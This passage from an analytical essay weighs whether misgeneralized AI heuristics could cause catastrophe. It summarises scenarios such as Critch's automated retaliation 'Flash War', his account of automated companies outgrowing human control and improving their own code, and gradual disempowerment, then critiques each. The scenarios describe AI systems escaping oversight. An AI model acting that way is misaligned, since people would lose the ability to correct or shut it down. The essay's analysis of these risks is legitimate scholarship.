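A harmful product can also have owners who defend it, even if the product itself can't plan or resist anything. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) mentions the tobacco industry, which used its money for decades to influence government policy and public attitudes. The World Health Organization estimates that tobacco killed about 100 million people in the 20th century. That is far more than the number in Chin's definition of a catastrophe, and most of them died after scientists had established the danger.

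Tobacco is strong evidence that institutions can let a profitable product kill on a catastrophic scale, but weak evidence that a misgeneralized heuristic could kill on that scale, because no known heuristic is nearly as deadly to its regular users as smoking is.

Even an owner who wants to remove a harmful system may find that too much depends on it. Suppose a hospital's scheduling software does €2 million of harm a year. Replacing it soon after installation would cost €3 million. Ten years later, the hospital has built its billing and staffing around the software, and replacement would cost €30 million. If the hospital looks five years ahead, replacing the software prevents €10 million of harm, which justifies the early cost but not the later one. This calculation assumes that the hospital counts all the harm to patients as its own loss, and many organizations wouldn't.

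Historians of technology call this lock-in. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, explains that it often comes more from sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate with others than from a technology's merits. Railway track widths, for example, were hard but possible to change. Britain needed an act of Parliament in 1846 to settle a dispute over them. The United States had more than 20 incompatible widths before its Civil War and largely standardized them afterward.

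There is less evidence of lock-in for learned heuristics. Software is usually easier to replace than railway track. The manufacturer of the health care score began testing a better version soon after hearing of the flaw. Some effects outlast the system that caused them, though. For example, people on X who turned off the ranked feed kept following accounts it had shown them.

### Harms that arrive before anyone can react

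In the flash crash of 2010, leading American share indices lost almost $1 trillion in value and recovered in less than half an hour. The crash shows that coupled programs can cause enormous losses before any regulator could meet to discuss them. It did not become a catastrophe because share prices can go back up, and regulators had time afterward to introduce new rules. A catastrophe of this type would require a failure that is equally fast and can't be undone.

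*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes an error that isn't corrected before it becomes catastrophic, in a short story called "Flash War". Two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons, and each sets its system to retaliate automatically with everything it has. One system malfunctions and reports an attack that isn't happening, and the war that follows kills everyone. In a second version, human officers receive the system's reports but have instructions to retaliate whenever it reports an attack, and everyone still dies.

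The monitoring system in this story doesn't have to plan. It could be a classifier that learned to recognize missile launches from recordings and then misclassified an event that looked like one. That error would be capability misgeneralization under the earlier definitions. All the system's destructive power comes from the weapons and the order to use them.

This is the clearest route from a shallow heuristic to catastrophe, and there would be no chance to correct the heuristic after its first failure. It is hard to reconcile with Hubinger's view that serious risk requires optimization, unless the work of the people who built the weapons counts as optimization. How likely it is depends on whether governments would ever give a machine this power. Critch gives no probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis.

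Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a civilian case. If one AI agent controlled almost every consumer device, its misbehavior could destroy data on a catastrophic scale. The company responsible would probably go out of business, but only after the damage was done. They propose preventing any company from having so much control.

### Small harms that weaken a society

Even if no single system does catastrophic harm, many moderate harms might add up to a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risk, in which a single event such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine ruins humanity, from accumulative risk. In the second, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Climate change is similar, since each emission of greenhouse gas does almost nothing alone.

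Whether harms accumulate depends on how quickly a society recovers from them. Suppose its resilience starts at 100 points, AI-related disruptions remove three points a year, and repairs restore two. After 60 years it has 40 points left, so a 40-point shock that it could have survived at the start would destroy it. If repairs restored three points a year, resilience would stay at 100. A list of harms therefore doesn't show that society is getting weaker unless the harms are compared with the rate of repair.

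Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. It is called "the perfect storm MISTER" after the harms it combines: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets collapse, people riot, distrust keeps governments from cooperating, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

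Shallow heuristics could do some of this damage. Feeds could spread the fabricated stories, and trading programs could deepen the market crash. But the scenario also includes personalized manipulation that adapts to each target, networks of hijacked devices that act as agents, and laboratories that use AI to make deadlier pathogens. These require much more capable systems, human attackers, or both.

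Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a disruption can spread worldwide and become catastrophic, but most economies recovered, so it does little to show that such a collapse would be permanent, as an existential catastrophe must be. Narayanan and Kapoor also take gradual social harms very seriously, but consider them unlikely to be existential.

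### When people supply the planning

The cyberattack in Kasirzadeh's scenario illustrates how a person could provide the planning and the understanding of how to gain power that an AI system lacks. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that AI becomes an existential danger when one system combines both of these with advanced capabilities. If software were extremely good at hacking and persuasion but had no plans of its own, the person using it could choose the targets, decide when to strike and hide the operation from the authorities.

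Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, shows how this works on a smaller scale. According to Chin, it reportedly wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. People spent years gathering intelligence and planning the attack, but the worm itself had no strategy.

The danger this argument describes may well be real, but it is misuse rather than misgeneralization. A misgeneralized heuristic pursues something its designers and users didn't want, whereas better training would make a weapon more dangerous by helping it destroy what its user wants destroyed. Varied training data and better tests can reveal a wrong proxy, but stopping an attacker takes access controls, police work and stronger defenses. An attacker also makes the first premise of the correction argument irrelevant, because a person who plans will hide and resist even if the software doesn't.

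Some harm comes from both deliberate misuse and a wrong proxy. The military propagandists in Myanmar acted deliberately, and a ranking formula that favored comments and shares probably helped them. A proxy that people exploit is harder to correct than an ordinary fault, because they will look for a way around every fix.

### Competition that no single company can stop

Critch's other stories, which involve no attacker, are about "robust agent-agnostic processes". These processes tend to continue even if someone disturbs one participant, and it doesn't much matter who carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and the people at the front can swap places with those at the back without changing where the group ends up.

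In the main story, companies buy software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. It works so well that it gradually replaces the managers, and companies that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with one another, faster than any government can follow. They also supply people with cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that they do any harm. By the time people agree that the companies are a threat, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

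In one version of Critch's scenario, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another, the banks automate instead of being left behind. The outcome is the same because competition keeps favoring whoever automates fastest. Making one company's software safer, or shutting that company down, would not stop the process.

If this is possible, seeing a harm and wanting to stop it isn't enough to correct it. But the story doesn't show that shallow heuristics could cause this. Although no single system in the story has a plan to take over, the management software can plan from the start, and it later runs entire companies and improves its own code.

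Critics have also questioned whether the systems in the story could be serving their owners, since shareholders need oxygen, and software that served them well would warn them and help them negotiate with other companies. Critch has replied that serving an owner is a matter of degree. Each board lets its automated chief executive consult it less often because consultation slows the company down, even though all the boards would prefer that everyone slowed down together. This is a believable account of how companies might accept small losses of control, but it is less believable when everyone's survival is at stake, because every board then has an overwhelming reason to reach an agreement.

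Critch points out that processes of this kind can also be beneficial. Error correction may be one example. If a regulator overlooks a dangerous product, a journalist, a competitor or a lawyer may still expose it.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues question whether institutions would still have a reason to correct harms to people. In their view, economies and governments serve people partly because both depend on them. In the United States, wages and other payments for labor have stayed at about 60% of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments need people to pay taxes, fill offices and serve in the army. States funded mainly by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

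If AI did nearly all of this work, the need for people would fade. Elections might continue, but officials would rely on AI to advise them and to draft and carry out laws. Attempts to fix one problem could make another worse. For example, if a government supported everyone who had lost a job to AI, citizens would depend for their income on a government that no longer depended on their taxes.

People might notice the harm and still fail to stop it, because the companies that profit from automation could use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. They argue that disempowerment could become irreversible and end in an existential catastrophe.

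*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people who lose influence are permanently disempowered only if they have no realistic way of regaining it, and that depending on AI doesn't by itself make recovery unrealistic. A population that could still vote to take back control would not have suffered an existential catastrophe, however much it relied on AI.

Gradual disempowerment also requires AI that is better than people at almost all intellectual work. A risk score or a ranking formula can't replace a workforce, an army or a civil service. The argument doesn't depend on any particular system having a wrong proxy, since every AI could do exactly what its owner asked while people as a whole lost influence. It therefore provides little support for the claim that misgeneralized heuristics could be existentially dangerous, but it does give a reason not to assume that the institutions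 that correct harm today will always be able or willing to do so.

### The objection that people would fight back

In August 2026, Jedlička criticized both Kasirzadeh's scenario and gradual disempowerment for describing societies that move toward disaster with hardly any opposition. New technology has often provoked organized resistance. The Luddites, English textile workers, destroyed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. Resistance to AI has already included hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data, and demands by striking writers for rules on its use. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organize.

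Jedlička also doubts that the same process would happen everywhere, because the United States, China and the European Union have such different laws and institutions. And people may act before powerful AI arrives. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a reaction to the expectation of such AI that is strong enough to change how the AI develops.

The criticism goes too far in claiming that the scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulative risk is a zigzag, whose ups and downs represent partial recoveries. On resistance, Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government with advanced AI could predict unrest and suppress it before it became a threat, but this again assumes very capable systems. Jedlička's objection is much stronger against the idea that shallow heuristics alone could lead to disaster, because a ranking formula can't suppress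 unrest.

But resistance may not correct the harm. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that a revolt can fail and leave the existing order stronger, and that conflict over AI could turn violent. Fossil fuels were deeply entrenched by the time their effect on the climate became clear.

Jedlička also warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a danger only by the cases that people survived. Humanity's recovery from every past disaster is weak evidence about existential risk, because if it had failed to recover, nobody would be here to ask. The historical record is a better guide to serious and catastrophic harm, since both leave survivors who can count the failures.
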